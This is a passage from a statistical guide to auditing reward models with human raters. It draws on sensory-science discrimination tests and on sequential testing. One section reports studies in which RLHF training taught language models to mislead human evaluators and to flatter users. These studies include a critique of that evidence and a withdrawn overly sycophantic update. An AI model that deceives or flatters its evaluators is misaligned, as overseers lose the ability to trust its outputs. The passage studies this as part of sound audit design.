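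*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* quotes a rule of thumb that the number of controls should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. Under this rule, one rater who labelled all 1,353 pairs would see 37 controls, and uncertainty in q alone would leave a standard error of almost 9 points. The rule comes from work on tasks such as estimating prices, and an audit that has to separate 10% from 15% needs far more controls.

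An antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, in April 2020 had this problem. Of 3,330 volunteers, 50 (1.5%) tested positive. The survey's first version used accuracy data in which the test gave 3 false positives among 371 samples known to be negative. That suggests a false-positive rate of 0.8%, but the true rate could easily have been 1.5%, enough to explain every positive result. When Cai and colleagues allowed for this uncertainty, their exact 95% interval for the share of people with antibodies included zero.

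### When raters and reward model make the same mistakes

The correction assumes that raters are equally accurate whether the reward model is right or wrong. Let q₁ be their accuracy on just the pairs that the reward model gets wrong, and q their accuracy overall. Repeating the derivation with both shows that the auditor's estimate will be

e × (2q₁ − 1) / (2q − 1)

The estimate is correct when q₁ equals q. If raters notice only half of the reward model's errors, the estimate is zero, no matter how common those errors are.

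If the same pairs are hard for both the reward model and the raters, that alone makes q₁ lower than q. Suppose that on the easier half of the pairs the reward model errs 2% of the time and raters are 95% accurate, while on the harder half the reward model errs 18% of the time and raters are 65% accurate. Overall, e is 10% and q is 80%, but D is 23.6%, so the correction estimates e at only 6%. If the auditor can sort the pairs by difficulty beforehand, correcting each half with its own q and averaging the results gives the correct 10%. Edwards and colleagues recommend the same approach for medical tests whose accuracy varies between groups of patients.

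Sorting by difficulty doesn't help when the reward model has learned its mistakes from people. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises a 2024 analysis of the HH-RLHF labels by Sharma and colleagues, which found that human evaluators tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Training against reward models built on such preferences sometimes made answers less truthful and more agreeable. A rater who also prefers agreeable answers will make the same mistake as the reward model, and the audit will record the model's choice as correct.

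Ordinary accuracy checks can miss other damage from bad labels. When Wu flipped 10% of the training labels at random, the reward models agreed with the test labels only 0.9 points less often. Mistakes in the test labels hide part of the loss in accuracy. If those labels were 75% accurate, the real drop was about 1.8 points. At higher rates of flipping, the reward models relied more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were flipped.

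To test for shared errors, an expert has to check pairs on which the raters and the reward model agree. Suppose D is 25% and q is 75%, so the corrected error rate is zero. If the reward model actually errs on 10% of pairs and raters notice half of those errors, joint mistakes make up 5% of all pairs and one in 15 agreements. An expert who checks 60 agreements would find about four joint mistakes on average and have a 98% chance of finding at least one. Rechecking only the disagreements would find no joint mistakes. The expert needs more time, better tools or more knowledge than the raters had, or they may make the same mistakes.

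### Raters misled by optimised outputs

Raters' accuracy can also fall during training, because training rewards flaws they overlook. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small language models. One answered questions about long passages and was rewarded by a model trained on human judgements. The other wrote programs and was rewarded for passing two simple tests, which stood in for the checks people tend to make. Human evaluators had 3 minutes to judge each answer and 10 minutes to judge each program.

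Training hardly made the outputs more correct, but it made people accept them more often. In programming, the share of wrong human judgements rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and the share of incorrect programs that evaluators accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. In one of the two question-answering set-ups, wrong judgements rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. The evaluators judged single outputs, so these figures don't translate directly into a q for pairs. If they did, the rise in wrong judgements in programming would mean that telling 10% from 15% takes about 83,000 pairs instead of about 4,100.

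Later work has weakened this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the question-answering model was given only the start of each passage, which in 86–88% of examples was too little to determine the answer. The reward model wasn't given the passage at all. Training under these conditions could teach the model to sound right without teaching it to be right. When they reran one set-up with a newer model and full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of its prompts had also been cut short. They still consider the general risk plausible, but the 2024 experiment is better evidence that raters can be misled than of how much ordinary training misleads them.

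There is other evidence of this general risk. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80%, and increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and misleading use of true statements in a test about marketplace products. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that was too flattering to be reliable. An auditor should therefore measure q again on the current policy's responses, using experts with enough time to check them. Edwards and colleagues make the equivalent point about medical tests, whose measured accuracy must hold for the people in the main study.

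### Pairs on which people really differ

Raters can disagree without either being mistaken. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), ten professional designers, in two panels of five, compared AI-generated designs on criteria such as typography and colour. They agreed more than chance, but only moderately. *TASTE* reports a ceiling of 74.1% for a single rater's agreement with the majority of five. That is close to the 75% in the worked example, but if the designers disagree because their tastes differ, more careful raters wouldn't raise it much.

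Agreement rates can't separate differences in taste from rater mistakes. If 80% of people prefer one response, two attentive raters will agree 68% of the time. Two raters will also agree 68% of the time if every pair has a clear right answer and each rater independently gets 20% of pairs wrong. Separating taste from error takes several labels per item and raters who each label many items, and even then the answer is uncertain. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, tried this on a dataset of emotions in text with about three labels per item. The estimated share of a classifier's errors that came from real differences between people ranged from 38% to 100%, depending on the statistical method. The only firm conclusion was that the share was at least about a third.

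How such pairs count depends on the reference judgement. If people split 60–40, the best reward model has an error rate of 40% on that pair when the reference is one random person's choice, and zero when it is the majority choice of the population. An even split has no majority, and a forced label will disagree with the reward model half the time, whichever response the model scores higher. Suppose a fifth of the audit pairs are evenly split, and on the rest e is 10% and q is 90%. The overall disagreement rate is then 24.4%, and correcting it with a q of 90% gives an error rate of 18%. To avoid this, the auditor can have a separate panel identify evenly split pairs before the audit and leave them out of the error rate.

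## Which comparison to ask for: experiments from sensory science

Raters' accuracy depends partly on the question the auditor asks. Auditors usually ask which of two responses is better, but they could also show three responses and ask which is the odd one out. Food companies face the same choice when they test whether customers can taste a change in a recipe, and sensory scientists have compared the possible questions for decades. With the same products and the same tasters, one common test can need ten times as many trials as another.

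### Four forced-choice tests

In two-alternative forced choice, or 2-AFC, the taster gets one sample of each product and picks the one with more of a named attribute, such as sweetness. Someone who can't tell them apart will be right half the time.

In the duo-trio test, the taster tries a reference sample, then another sample of the same product and one of the other product, and picks the one that matches the reference. Guessing succeeds half the time here too. In the triangle test, the taster gets two samples of one product and one of the other, in random order, and picks the odd one out, so guessing succeeds a third of the time. In the tetrad test, the taster sorts four samples, two of each product, into matching pairs. Four samples can be split into pairs in three ways, so guessing also succeeds a third of the time.

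Only the 2-AFC test names the attribute that tasters should compare. In the duo-trio, triangle and tetrad tests, tasters can use any difference they notice, which is useful when nobody knows what a new recipe has changed. According to the standards organisation ASTM (2018), the duo-trio test is statistically less efficient than the triangle test but easier for the people taking it.

Since guesses are sometimes right, the share of correct answers overstates how often tasters notice the difference. If pg is the guessing rate and pd the probability that a taster really notices the difference, the probability of a correct answer is

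pc = pg + pd(1 − pg), so pd = (pc − pg) / (1 − pg)

A teaching script from the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) gives the example of 45 correct answers in 100 triangle tests of a sweetener. Guessing alone would produce about 33, and the formula gives a pd of 17.5%. For a two-way choice, the formula describes the same rater who either attends or flips a coin, where pd is the attention rate and pc is the accuracy q.

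### Why naming the attribute helps

The value of pd depends on the test as well as on the products and the tasters. In eight studies whose data are in the DTU script, tasters took a triangle test and a three-alternative forced choice (3-AFC) test on the same products. A 3-AFC test also uses two samples of one product and one of the other, but it asks which sample has the most of a named attribute. The guessing rate is 1/3 in both tests, yet tasters did better in 3-AFC in all eight studies. In the largest study, with 720 trials of each test, they were right 50.4% of the time in the triangle test and 74.9% in 3-AFC. The formula gives a pd of 26% for the triangle test and 62% for 3-AFC.

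This puzzle is known as Gridgeman's paradox. The sensory scientist Jan Frijters explained it by the difference between the two tasks, according to an *Obituary* of him. His explanation assumes that impressions of a sample vary between tastings and follow a bell curve. D-prime (d′) is the distance between the average impressions of the two products, divided by the standard deviation of a single impression. The DTU script describes products as almost indistinguishable at a d′ of 0.2, confusable at 1 and obviously different at 4.

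In 2-AFC, the taster picks the sample that seems stronger and is wrong only when the noise reverses the order. The difference between two impressions has a standard deviation of √2, so

pc = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A d′ of 1 gives 76% correct answers. The formula resembles the Bradley–Terry model, which gives 73% for a lead of one point.

A taster who doesn't know which attribute to judge has to compare distances between samples. *Fast likelihood evaluation for multivariate sensory discrimination models* (Greengard, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which the taster picks the sample whose impression lies farthest from the other two. When d′ is 1, two samples of the same product seem more than one unit apart 48% of the time, so the taster often pairs the wrong two and only 42% of answers are correct.

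The same d′ can therefore produce very different scores. In the largest of the eight studies, the triangle results imply a d′ of 1.49 and the 3-AFC results a d′ of 1.43, so the paradox almost disappears.

The next table gives the fewest tests needed to detect a d′ of 1 with at least 80% power and at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. The figures come from the exact binomial distribution and assume independent answers.

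| Test | Names the attribute | Guessing rate | Correct answers at d′ = 1 | Tests needed | Samples to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-AFC | Yes | 1/2 | 76.0% | 23 | 46 |
| 3-AFC | Yes | 1/3 | 63.4% | 16 | 48 |
| Tetrad | No | 1/3 | 49.4% | 61 | 244 |
| Triangle | No | 1/3 | 41.8% | 202 | 606 |
| Duo-trio | No | 1/2 | 58.2% | 228 | 684 |

With the same three samples, naming the attribute reduces the number of tests needed from 202 to 16. This works only if the products differ in that attribute. If the new recipe is saltier, asking about sweetness may not reveal the difference.

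A preference question has a similar advantage over an odd-one-out question, because the taster can pick the sample that seems best without comparing distances. *Preference gives more consistent judgments than oddity only if the task can be modeled as forced choice* reports an experiment in which tasters did no better on preference questions than on odd-one-out questions when both required the same kind of decision. This result counts against the view of some researchers that preferences are more consistent because people are more sensitive when judging what they like.

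The formula also shows how hard it is to improve rater accuracy. If all pairs were equally difficult, a q of 75% would correspond to a d′ of 0.95 and a q of 90% to a d′ of 1.81. Raising accuracy from 75% to 90% would therefore mean almost halving the noise in raters' judgements, for example by giving clearer instructions or choosing raters who know the subject better.

### Do extra samples cancel the gain?

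The table assumes that d′ stays the same however many samples a test uses, but each extra sample can lower it by tiring the taster, dulling the palate or straining the memory. The tetrad and triangle tests have the same guessing rate, so the tetrad test remains more powerful as long as tasters answer it correctly more often. If the true d′ is 1 in a triangle test, the tetrad test keeps its advantage unless the fourth sample lowers d′ below about 0.70.

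Garcia, Ennis and Prinyawiwatkul (2012) tested this with children in *A large-scale experimental comparison of the tetrad and triangle tests in children*. A fourth sample might be expected to affect children more than adults. The measured d′ was lower in the tetrad test, but the drop was small enough that the tetrad test remained more powerful.

In theory, adding samples helps less when the question already names an attribute. In the specified tetrad test, tasters pick the two samples out of four that have more of the named attribute, and a guesser is right one time in six. Its theoretical advantage over 2-AFC is slight, so Ennis and Jesionka had argued against using it. *Reconsidering the Specified Tetrad Test* (Garcia, Ennis and Prinyawiwatkul, 2013) compared the two tests in another large experiment and found the specified tetrad test significantly more sensitive. If the values in its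 sample held for the whole population, one specified tetrad test would be more powerful than two rounds of 2-AFC, which also use four samples. The paper called for more research before anyone relies on that result.

Kang and Vickers (2026), in *The 2-out-of-5 and the triangle test have similar sensitivity*, compared the triangle test with the two-out-of-five test, in which tasters sort five samples into a group of two and a group of three, and guessing succeeds one time in ten. Fourteen trained participants compared two concentrations of sugar in iced tea. They took more tastes in the two-out-of-five test than in the triangle test, but their sense of taste adapted by a similar amount. The estimated pd was 0.40 with five samples and 0.36 with three. If those values are right, 80% power takes 11 two-out-of-five tests (55 samples) or 30 triangle tests (90 samples). With only 14 participants,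 the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss of sensitivity in the two-out-of-five test.

A test can also give more consistent results without giving a higher average. In *The observed variance of dʹ estimates* (Hautus, van Hout and colleagues, 2022), seven judges tasted orange essence in water at three levels of difficulty, set separately for each judge. The average d′ did not differ significantly among the triangle test, the tetrad test and a 2-AFC test that began with a reminder sample. But at the hardest level, estimates from the 2-AFC test varied less than those from the other two. Many audit pairs are also hard, and when estimates vary less, it takes fewer trials to reach a given precision.

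These experiments show that extra samples don't always reduce sensitivity as much as tasters and researchers might fear. They are weak evidence about text, because tasting a sip takes seconds while reading a long response takes minutes.

### Failing to find a difference does not prove sameness

A difference test assumes that tasters are guessing and looks for evidence that they aren't. With too few trials, it can miss a large difference. Christensen works through an experiment with 20 duo-trio tests, where a significant result requires at least 15 correct answers. If tasters notice the difference half the time, the experiment has only a 62% chance of detecting it. In the other 38% of cases, a careless analyst might conclude that the products are the same.

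A similarity test starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is at least as large as some limit, and the researcher looks for evidence that it is smaller. The researcher has to choose the limit, because no finite experiment can show that the difference is exactly zero. In another of Christensen's examples, the limit is a pd of 1/3, which means 66.7% correct answers in a duo-trio test. With 100 tests, the products pass as similar if tasters give no more than 58 correct answers. Products with no difference pass 95.6% of the time, but products with a true pd of 20%, still well below the limit, pass only 37.7% of the time.

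Very small experiments can't show similarity even when the results look ideal. Christensen considers a 3-AFC experiment with 15 tests and 4 correct answers, one fewer than guessing would produce on average. The best estimate of pd is zero, but the 95% interval goes up to 33%, and the experiment can't establish that pd is below 20%.

For similarity tests, ASTM (2004) advises choosing a smaller beta than alpha, because missing a real difference is the more serious mistake. In the earlier 20-pair audit that fails a reward model at 5 errors, beta is instead more than five times alpha. An auditor who passes a model whenever its error rate isn't significantly above the acceptable rate doesn't use beta at all.

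### Power can fall as the number of tests rises

Extra trials usually raise power, but adding a few can lower it. Christensen calculates that at least 297 triangle tests are needed for 80% power at a d′ of 0.9. The power is 80.2% with 297 tests but falls to 77.4% with 300.

The reason is that the number of correct answers has to be a whole number. With 297 tests, 113 correct answers are enough for a significant result. With 300 tests, guessing would produce 114 or more correct answers slightly more than 5% of the time, so the requirement rises to 115. The three extra tests add only about one correct answer on average, while the requirement rises by two. The actual risk of a false alarm also falls, from about 4.9% to 3.9%.

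Power reaches 80% again at 302 tests, but it drops below 80% at some larger numbers. It stays at 80% or more only from 318 tests onwards. Christensen and Brockhoff (2023) call this number the "stable exact" sample size in *Thurstonian Models for Sensory Discrimination*, the manual for the free software package sensR. Ennis and Jesionka proposed this way of choosing a sample size in 2011. It is useful when the experimenter can't be sure how many participants will turn up.

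The same thing happens in reward model audits, and the drop can be larger when the audit is small. With 20 pairs, an e0 of 10% and an e1 of 30%, failing the model at 5 or more errors gives 76.2% power. With 21 pairs, that limit would raise alpha to 5.2%, so the auditor has to raise the limit to 6, which reduces power to 63.7%. If some planned labels may go missing or arrive late, the auditor should calculate the limit and both risks for each possible number of pairs.

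### Which tests transfer to text

The usual comparison of two responses is already a two-alternative forced choice, which suits an audit of error rates. Raters asked only "Which response is better?" may judge by tone, length or accuracy, so the auditor should name the quality that the reference judgement measures, such as whether a medical answer is correct and safe. A yes-or-no question such as "Is this response good enough?" would add another problem, because some people say yes more readily than others, whatever the quality.

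The triangle test could help show whether people notice a difference between two responses that the reward model scores far apart. If the model scores one response three points higher than another but readers can't tell them apart, the gap may reflect something that doesn't matter to them. This doesn't prove the model is wrong, because readers can overlook a serious factual or coding error.

For this test, the auditor has to generate the two "same" samples separately from one policy. If they were identical texts, a rater could match them word for word without noticing anything about quality. For one prompt, the rater might see two responses from the old policy and one from the new policy, in random order, and pick the odd one out.

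The triangle test is also less suited to fresh outputs. ASTM limits it to homogeneous products and recommends a different method if people can often distinguish two samples of the same product. Two responses from one language model may give different advice or even reach opposite conclusions, so the test measures whether the difference between the policies stands out from the variation within each. If this variation is as large as the rater's own perceptual noise, a d′ of 1 falls to 1/√2, or 0.71, and the number of triangle tests needed rises from 202 to about 720.

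The test can still work when two systems have distinct styles. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), expert annotators correctly identified whether text came from a person or a language model in 87.6% of about 9,000 examples. These experts were looking for a particular difference, so ordinary raters asked an open question would probably do worse. The result applies to the sources as a whole and doesn't show whether readers would notice the difference in a particular audit pair.

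Undirected tests also require much more reading. If a response takes two minutes to read, the 23 comparisons that 2-AFC needs in the earlier table take about an hour and a half, while 202 triangle tests take about 20 hours. Longer sessions may also tire the raters, which could lower d′. Giving raters the same reference text throughout would reduce the reading, and there is some evidence that a constant reference helps in tasting. *Unspecified duo-trio tests* tested whether 263 untrained tasters given a constant reference could use the more powerful 2-AFC strategy without being told which attribute to compare. With text, though, a constant reference would mean using only one prompt, and the result might not hold for other prompts.

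### Noticing a difference is not the same as preferring

*Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* applied this approach to the output of AI systems. It compared four systems that remove noise from speech recordings, along with clean recordings. The study used 45 four-second clips, with three pairings for each clip, and each of the 92 listeners completed 30 triangle trials and 30 preference trials. Audio avoids the difficulty with identical texts because a listener can hear the same clip twice without recognising that the files are identical.

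Listeners picked the odd clip in 1,775 of 2,541 trials, or 70%, which corresponds to a pd of 55%. Average scores for the different pairings ranged from 56% to 83%, all well above the guessing rate. Scores for individual clips varied more, from 34% (close to guessing) to 100%. An auditor should expect similar variation between prompts and use many of them, instead of giving many raters the same few prompts.

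Listeners could distinguish one of the systems, MambAttention, from clean recordings, but on average they liked both equally. An audit based only on whether listeners could hear a difference would have counted one they didn't care about. Automatic quality scores predicted both results poorly. Scores from PESQ, a widely used measure, had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners could hear a difference, although another program's scores had a correlation of 0.62.

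*Large sensory analysis of vegetables from conventional, organic and no-till practices* (Loustau, Lefer and Ducos, 2022) reports a similar example from food, in which 942 untrained consumers in 15 panels took triangle tests. The odd sample was correctly picked by 442 of them, compared with the 314 expected from guessing, for a pd of about 20%. The difference was significant in 10 panels, but a preference for one farming method was significant in only 4, and two of those contradicted each other. Part of this gap is due to the lower power of the preference analysis, which used only the people who had answered the triangle test correctly.

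Asking both questions about the same three samples may also distort the preference. *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference test* used pairs of orange juices that were easy to confuse and that researchers expected to be about equally liked. Among 256 consumers, being the odd sample in a set of three affected which juice people preferred. An auditor who wants both answers should therefore collect preferences on separate pairs.

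### Whether to allow "no preference"

When a test offers a "no preference" option to avoid forced guesses, people use it less than they should. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave more than 2,000 consumers pairs of samples that were meant to be identical. In the tests with potato chips and a single "no preference" option, only about 30% chose it. Moving the option on the form made no significant difference, but offering two or three versions of it raised the share to as much as 60%.

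The share also depends on who the raters are. When the two grapefruit juices were identical, 24% of answers from 96 American tasters were "no preference", compared with 9% from 192 Japanese tasters (Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues, 2019, *Biases in paired preference tests*). An auditor who compared tie rates between languages could easily mistake a difference in how people answer for a difference in the reward model.

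The next table shows how many pairs it takes to distinguish a 10% error rate from a 15% one, with an alpha of 5% and 80% power. The rater is the earlier one who attends to half of the pairs and guesses on the rest. We assume that this rater never marks a tie when attending and that the auditor drops every tie.

| Share of guesses marked as ties | Pairs needed (about) |
|---|---|
| None | 2,109 |
| 9% | 1,980 |
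| 30% | 1,670 |
| 60% | 1,210 |
| All | 506 |

If raters chose the tie option as rarely as tasters did in the potato chip tests, it would reduce the number of pairs needed by about a fifth, compared with the three-quarters possible with perfect use.

Dropping ties can also make the reward model look more accurate than it is, because raters are most likely to call a tie on hard pairs, where the model may make most of its mistakes. In the earlier example, the error rate was 2% on the easier half of the pairs and 18% on the harder half. If raters marked half of the harder pairs as ties, dropping those pairs would lower the measured e from 10% to 7.3%.

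Sensory scientists sometimes handle ties by comparing the answers with those for a "placebo" pair of identical samples. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) showed that one published version of this comparison gives too many false alarms unless the placebo figures come from a very large sample. It identified two tests that work well with samples of ordinary size. But a placebo pair is hard to make for text, because raters can see at once that two responses are identical, and two separately generated responses from one system may differ in quality.

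The option is still worth offering because it separates people who have no preference from people who disagree, which a forced choice mixes together. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* included it for this reason, although the international standard for paired comparisons doesn't. Listeners expressed a preference in 68% of trials. By separating the two groups, the option helps auditors find out whether a large difference in reward reflects anything people care about.

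To measure an error rate, the auditor should make raters choose one response in every pair and then ask how sure they were. This keeps the hard pairs in the count, and the raters' stated certainty can show where the reward model disagrees with confident raters. If the auditor allows ties, the plan should state how to count them before labeling starts, and the auditor should report the number of ties beside the error rate.

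## When an audit may stop early: the theory of sequential testing

An audit designed to tell a 10% error rate from a 15% one uses 253 pairs, and the reward model fails if it makes 34 or more errors. An auditor who reaches the 34th error early can stop there, because the remaining labels can't change the verdict. If the true error rate is 30%, the 34th error comes after about 113 pairs on average. Stopping any earlier, or passing a good reward model early, requires a test designed for early stopping.

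### Why repeated looks raise the false alarm rate

Running an ordinary test every so often and stopping at the first significant result raises the risk of failing a good reward model. The first section's limits of 5 errors in 20 pairs and 8 errors in 40 have alphas of 4.3% and 4.2% when e0 is 10%. Suppose the auditor applies the 20-pair limit and, if the model passes, collects 20 more pairs and applies the 40-pair limit. The first test fails 4.3% of good reward models, and another 2.4% have 4 errors or fewer at the first test and 8 or more at the second, so the total risk of a false failure is 6.7%.

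Each extra look at the data raises the chance of a false alarm. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated 20,000 two-group studies with no real effect, testing after every 10 participants per group. By 100 participants per group, 19.5% of the studies had produced a significant result at the 5% level, and by 1,000 per group, 37.6% had. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, found a similar pattern with forced choices between two profiles, which are closer to audit labels. Testing after every 10 respondents, from 100 up to 2,500, gave a false alarm in about 35% of simulations. Both papers used two-sided tests, so the exact figures don't carry over to an audit that tests only for too many errors.

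If sampling can go on forever, stopping at the first significant result makes a false alarm certain (*Hypothesis testing with e-values*, a 2024 textbook). The observed error rate approaches the true one as labels accumulate, but the threshold for significance shrinks at about the same speed, so random variation always has another chance to cross it. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) also simulated the more careful rule of stopping only when the result is significant and a sample-size calculator shows that there are enough data. The false alarm rate was still more than double the intended 5% after 10,000 observations.

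### Wald's test

The classical solution comes from Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. After every label, the auditor compares how well the two error rates, e0 and e1, explain the labels so far. Assume again that every label is right. If k of the first n labels disagree with the reward model, the likelihood ratio is

LR = (e1/e0)^k × [(1 − e1)/(1 − e0)]^(n − k)

The likelihood ratio (LR) starts at 1, rises with each disagreement and falls with each agreement. The auditor fails the model when LR reaches an upper boundary A, passes it when LR falls to a lower boundary B, and otherwise collects another label.

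A short argument gives the boundaries. Any sequence of labels that ends at or above A is at least A times as probable under e1 as under e0. Adding up all such sequences gives the power on one side and alpha on the other, so 1 − beta is at least A × alpha. By the same reasoning, beta is at most B × (1 − alpha). Wald's test uses the limiting values:

A = (1 − beta)/alpha and B = beta/(1 − alpha)

The real risks differ slightly from the targets because the last label usually moves LR a little past a boundary. With a target alpha of 5% and a target beta of 20%, the boundaries are A = 16 and B = 0.21. The real alpha can't exceed 1/16, or 6.25%, the real beta can't exceed 21.1%, and their sum can't exceed 25%.

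For 10% against 15%, each disagreement multiplies LR by 1.5 and each agreement multiplies it by 0.944. Taking logarithms turns the boundaries into two parallel lines, which an auditor can draw on paper before the first label arrives:

fail if k ≥ 0.124n + 5.99, and pass if k ≤ 0.124n − 3.37

The earliest possible pass comes after 28 labels without an error, and the earliest possible failure after 7 errors in a row.

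To find the expected number of labels, divide the expected final value of ln LR by its average change per label. A disagreement adds 0.4055 and an agreement subtracts 0.0572. If e is 10%, the average change is

0.10 × 0.4055 − 0.90 × 0.0572 = −0.0109

The audit ends near ln B = −1.558 with probability 95% and near ln A = 2.773 with probability 5%, for an average of −1.342. Dividing this by the average change per label gives 123 labels. If e is 15%, the average change is 0.0122 and the average end point is 1.906, which gives 156 labels. The true averages are a few per cent higher, again because of the overshoot at the boundary. No other test with the same two risks needs fewer labels on average at either e0 or e1.

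### The version for taste panels

ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2019), also known as ISO 16820, gives sensory scientists a standard procedure for stopping early. It applies Wald's test to the forced-choice tests of the previous section. A panel leader plots the number of correct answers against the number of trials and stops when the plot crosses a boundary line.

The worked example is about choosing panel members. Each trainee takes a series of triangle tests, in which a guesser is right a third of the time. The standard sets the minimum acceptable ability at noticing the difference in half of the trials, which means 2/3 correct answers. The risk of accepting a guesser is 5%, and the risk of rejecting a trainee with the minimum ability is 10%. The boundaries for the number of correct answers after n trials are

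0.5n − 1.624 (reject the trainee) and 0.5n + 2.085 (accept the trainee)

With these numbers, each correct answer doubles the likelihood ratio, because 2/3 is twice 1/3, and each wrong answer halves it. The upper boundary is 0.90/0.05 = 18 and the lower one is 0.10/0.95 ≈ 0.105. Trainee A gets every trial right, so the ratio goes 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, and the leader accepts the trainee after five trials. Trainee B gets the first trial wrong, the next two right and all the rest wrong. The ratio is 1/8 after seven trials, just above the lower boundary, and 1/16 after eight, so the leader rejects the trainee.

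The ISO standard's suggestion to lower the minimum ability from 50% to 40% to reach decisions sooner seems to be backwards, because the change brings the two hypotheses closer together. By Wald's formula, the expected number of trials rises from about 9 to 14 for a guesser and from about 10 to 16 for a trainee with exactly the minimum ability. An auditor who wants a shorter test has to move e0 and e1 further apart or accept larger risks.

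### How many labels an audit saves

To allow for rater mistakes, the auditor again replaces e0 and e1 with disagreement rates, which are 30% and 32.5% when q is 75%. Each disagreement then multiplies the likelihood ratio by only 1.083 and each agreement by 0.964. The next table gives the expected number of labels by Wald's approximation, with an alpha of 5% and a beta of 20%.

| True error rate | Labels if raters are always right | Labels if q = 75% |
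|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46 | 360 |
| 10% | 123 | 930 |
| 12.4% | 186 | 1,480 |
| 15% | 156 | 1,300 |
| 20% | 77 | 620 |
| Fixed plan, any rate | 253 | 2,109 |

The saving is about half for a reward model at the acceptable rate and more than a third for one at the rejectable rate. It is largest when the reward model is much better or much worse than the auditor's two rates. The same pattern appears in industrial inspection, where sequential plans can save up to 85% of the items in a fixed plan when batches are very good, according to ISO's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2017).

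A sequential audit is as vulnerable as a fixed plan to a wrong value of q, the assumed accuracy of the raters. Suppose the auditor assumes 75% but the raters are really 72% accurate. A reward model with an error rate of 10% then disagrees with 32.4% of the labels, which is almost exactly the rate the auditor expects from a bad model, so it fails the audit about 77% of the time. In a sequential audit, raters may also tire as it goes on, and their extra mistakes look just like a rising error rate in the reward model.

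The pairs also have to come in random order. If the easy prompts come first, a reward model may pass before the test reaches the hard ones.

### Long runs, and a cap to end them

Wald's test is slowest when the true error rate lies between e0 and e1, because neither hypothesis fits the labels better than the other. At 12.4%, the slope of the two boundary lines, the likelihood ratio has no tendency to rise or fall and reaches a boundary only by chance. The test then needs 186 labels on average, fewer than the fixed plan's 253, but roughly a quarter of audits would need more than 253 and about one in 15 would need more than 500. When alpha and beta are very small, even the average exceeds the fixed plan's. If both are 0.1%, Wald's test needs an average of about 2,060 labels at the worst error rate, compared with 1,650 for a fixed plan.

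An auditor with a limited budget needs a cap on the number of comparisons. ISO's inspection standard sets a cap before inspection begins, along with a cutoff for deciding the result if inspection reaches the cap. Its calculated risks of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting take the cap into account. Adding a cap later would change both risks, so they would need to be recalculated.

In the example with perfect labels, only about 2% of audits would reach a cap of 500 labels, about twice the fixed plan, if e is 10% or 15%. The auditor could count every undecided audit as a failure, which can't raise beta but does raise alpha, by at most about 2 percentage points. That makes sense when passing a bad reward model is the worse mistake. The auditor could instead report that the error rate probably lies between e0 and e1, which may be more useful than either verdict.

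Some tests are designed for the worst case. The Kiefer–Weiss problem is to find the test that minimises the expected sample size at the least favourable error rate, rather than at e0 and e1. For yes-or-no outcomes, *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem for sampling from a Bernoulli population* (2021) gives algorithms that compute this test and compare it with Wald's test and a fixed plan. The test requires less evidence to stop as labels accumulate, so it has a maximum length. *Fading Boundaries* (2020) describes it as the best compromise between the usual and the worst-case sample size, but more complex to design and run. For most audits, Wald's test with a cap is simpler and nearly as good, provided the auditor accounts for the cap when calculating its risks.

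### Testing by betting

A newer approach uses almost the same calculation and gives a stronger guarantee. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that each new label will disagree with the reward model. If the model's error rate is 10% and every label is right, fair odds are 9 to 1, and the bettor can't expect to gain at those odds with any strategy. If the bettor's wealth still grows large, the error rate is probably above 10%.

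Suppose the bettor stakes 1/18 of current wealth on each label. A disagreement pays nine times the stake and multiplies wealth by 1.5. An agreement loses the stake and multiplies wealth by 0.944. These are the same factors as in Wald's test for 10% against 15%, so the bettor's wealth is the likelihood ratio. A bolder bettor who stakes 2/9 of wealth, the best share if the error rate is 30%, triples it with each disagreement and keeps 0.778 of it after each agreement. Here are five labels:

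| Label | Result | Wealth, staking 1/18 | Wealth, staking 2/9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | Agree | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 2 | Agree | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Disagree | 1.34 | 1.81 |
| 4 | Agree | 1.26 | 1.41 |
| 5 | Disagree | 1.90 | 4.23 |

The auditor fails the reward model when wealth reaches 1/alpha, which is 20 for an alpha of 5%. Neither bettor has reached 20 yet. By Ville's inequality, if the error rate is 10% or less, the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. A bettor who stops on reaching 20 still can't expect to end with more than the original 1, and if the probability of ending with 20 were above 1/20, the expected wealth would be more than 1. The bound holds for any number of looks and any reason for stopping, which is what "anytime-valid" means.

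The size of the stake affects how soon the audit can stop, but not its guarantee. If the true error rate is 30%, the bold bettor reaches a wealth of 20 after about 20 labels and the cautious one after about 37. If it is 15%, the cautious bettor needs about 245 labels, while the bold one tends to lose money even though the reward model is bad. The bettor may change the stake as labels come in, but must set it before seeing the next one. The stake must also be small enough that no result can push wealth below zero. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) calls this a safe bet.

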